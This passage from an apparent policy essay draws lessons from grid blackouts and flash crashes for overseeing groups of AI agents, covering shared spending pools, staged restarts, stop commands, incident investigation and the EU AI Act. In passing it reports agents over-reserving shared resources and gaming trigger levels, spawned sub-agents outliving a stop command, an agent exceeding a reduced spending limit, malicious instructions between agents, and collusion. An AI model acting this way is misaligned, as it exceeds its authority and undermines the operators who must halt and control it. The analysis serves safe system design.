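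Grid operators also limit how much generation or load can be lost at once. Limits on individual agents do not by themselves limit the agents' combined effect in this way. Suppose 200 purchasing agents may each spend $10,000 an hour, but their suppliers can fill only $500,000 of orders an hour. Together, they could order four times that amount. A limit of $2,500 each would keep the total safe but would block an ordinary $5,000 purchase. The agents could share a pool instead, with each one reserving part of the $500,000 before it orders and waiting if the pool is empty.

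A pool needs an operator that every agent must go through. Agents may also reserve more than they need, as five agents did when they shared a server in an earlier experiment. Reid and colleagues suggest quotas or prices for shared resources, backed by automatic limits that first slow the agents and then stop them. They also suggest hiding the trigger levels from participants to prevent gaming.

That advice conflicts with a lesson from San Diego, where the California operator had no alarm for the 8,000-amp threshold at San Onofre. Secret thresholds can cause the same problem between marketplaces, because an operator cannot allow for a halt it does not know about. US exchanges publish their thresholds, which let a task force notice that overnight trading in index futures stopped after a 5% fall while share trading stopped at 7%. The futures exchange then raised its limit to 7%. For AI agents,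 a compromise would be to reveal trigger levels to an independent reviewer and the operators of connected systems, but not to the agents.

### Controlled reconnection and separate islands

Restarting a group of agents can be as risky as stopping it. US markets reopen in stages after a halt. Futures now resume after 10 minutes and shares after 15, so that futures prices can guide share prices. Agents could restart in small batches, with those that check data restarting before those that spend money.

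Each agent would also have to check whether its task still made sense. In one example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to pay more than the new limit. An agent that restarts after a pause could make the same mistake unless it checks its permissions again. A supplier may also have shipped the goods by then, and neither company can undo that alone.

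A stop command may not reach every agent. Some agents start others to do part of their work, and these can keep running after the original agent has stopped. Reid and colleagues recommend that the command pass down to all of them, and that each also have a time limit in case the command fails.

A company could also turn its agents into an island. If a supplier's agents began sending malicious instructions, the company could cut its links to suppliers while its own agents kept working. The agents would need enough data, computing power and authority to carry on alone, just as San Diego needed enough generation, and the company would need staff who could take over the jobs that depend on outsiders.

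The main weakness of separating groups of agents is that they may have hidden connections. Two groups that exchange no messages may still use the same model provider or file store. Engineers would have to practise the separation, including the loss of shared services, before relying on it. They would also have to study how it affects everyone else, which Edison did not do at San Onofre.

### Public investigations

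Public reports on blackouts let power companies learn from failures elsewhere. Reid and colleagues find that databases of AI incidents mostly contain harms that are already public, while firms keep quiet about the smaller failures they discover internally. Those smaller failures are the most likely to reveal a dangerous combination of agents early.

An investigation of AI agents would need each firm's prompts, model versions and logs, as well as synchronised clocks and a common way to identify each agent. The trading records that Kirilenko and colleagues used to study the flash crash had most of the equivalent information, including the account behind each trade, its time to the second and its order within that second. AI developers would also have to keep old model versions, because investigators cannot rerun an event with a model that no longer exists.

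Even with complete logs, investigators may be unable to determine what caused a failure. Nugteren cites research in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of cases, and the exact step in only 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were unsure about 15 to 30% of them. When the harm comes from several agents' actions combined, there may be no single responsible agent. Replaying the events while changing one agent at a time would suit such cases better than reading the logs, and is easier with software than with a power grid.

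Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle. After Kirilenko and colleagues first published their results, the US futures regulator cut off academic access to the data they needed for further work. Regulators could protect trade secrets and still publish the sequence of events and the lessons, as FERC and NERC did for San Diego.

### Would better agents, or a single operator, be enough?

Many failures in groups of agents begin with one agent's mistake. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which miscoordination between agents accounted for roughly a third of failures, so about two-thirds had other causes. Another study looked at a team with a planner, an agent that carried out the plan and a critic. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few of the mistakes. Better planning by one agent would have prevented many of these failures without any new system-level rules.

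Multi-agent problems may also be less common in business than the number of experiments suggests. When Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026, few were deliberately building systems of connected agents, apart from coding tools. When several agents shared a job, often only one was active at a time, and it passed the full context to the next. Ordinary software with a few calls to a model can do some tasks without an agent.

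Putting every agent under one operator would remove several obstacles, because the operator could see all the instructions, test the whole group, change any agent and stop everything. In the experiments with shared resources, a single agent serving everyone also usually did better than a separate agent for each user.

But common ownership does not ensure that anyone does the necessary study. The Imperial Irrigation District never coordinated the S Line scheme with its own transformer relays. A single operator may also use one model throughout, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Competing firms cannot hand all their pricing to one operator without harming competition.

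Improving the agents is probably the most useful remedy when they share a goal and one organisation controls them. It is less likely to solve problems between firms, because an agent that serves its owner more skilfully may also take more of a shared resource, and better judgement will not give it access to a competitor's hidden settings.

### Does the EU AI Act cover combinations?

The EU AI Act deals mainly with individual systems and models, but it covers some combinations. Nugteren points to Article 72(2), which requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse how their systems interact with others once in use. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 would also treat linked components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a firm could not avoid the rules by, for example, splitting a recruitment system into several agents.

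The guidelines would not cover agents that different firms control and that cause harm together without sharing a high-risk purpose. Most of the Act may not apply to these agents individually either. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Those duties will not start until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the Act already addresses the risks of agents in principle, even though it does not define the term.

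A voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models calls for testing for collusion and miscoordination. Nugteren objects that this measures one model's tendencies and cannot detect problems that exist only when models interact. The objection is sound, but one of Nugteren's main examples supports it less than it appears to. The example is a study in which two models together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either alone. But the study examined how an adversary can misuse a combination of safe models, so a person had arranged the combination to cause harm.

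Incident reporting has a similar gap, because the EU's AI Act gives firms no way to combine their findings. Model developers report serious incidents to the AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. Each firm describes what it can see in its own logs. Nugteren recommends verifiable agent identities, logs that let investigators reconstruct an interaction, and pilot projects in which several providers test their agents together before standards bodies write detailed rules.

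### Who could order a joint study?

The August 2026 Australian report makes no policy recommendations, but for each risk it sets out who is able to act. Its three settings are agents under one organisation, agents under a shared agreement, and agents that meet on the open internet. Regulated industries deserve a separate row here, because a public authority may already supervise the firms:

| Who controls the agents | Who could order a joint study | Main difficulty |
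|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Its management | Departments may not realise that their agents interact |
| Several firms on one marketplace or under one agreement | The marketplace operator, or the firms through their contract | Firms may not want to reveal how their agents work |
| Several firms in a regulated industry | The industry's regulator | Some of the agents may belong to firms outside its authority |
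| Firms and individuals on the open internet | Nobody at present | Taking part is voluntary |

Financial regulation is a good model for the regulated case. In late 2019, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) directed its staff to request a task force on market-wide trading halts, so representatives of the exchanges, trading firms and futures markets were already meeting when trading halted in March 2020. That September, the SEC formally asked the exchanges and their industry body for a joint study, which they delivered six months later.

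The task force also showed why rehearsals are useful. Preparations for a 2019 test revealed that exchanges had different plans for reopening the day after a 20% market fall. They agreed on a common procedure and tested it together in September 2020. A regulator could require firms whose agents trade electricity or book hospital appointments to agree on common procedures and test them together before an accident happens.

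Like the makers of direct-current converters, firms could keep their models and code secret and let a neutral laboratory run their agents through a remote connection. The laboratory could change one agent's settings at a time and see which changes prevented the harm. If several changes would work, someone has to decide which firm must make its agent slower or less profitable. A regulator can impose that decision and a marketplace can make it a condition of entry, but a voluntary group would have to negotiate it.
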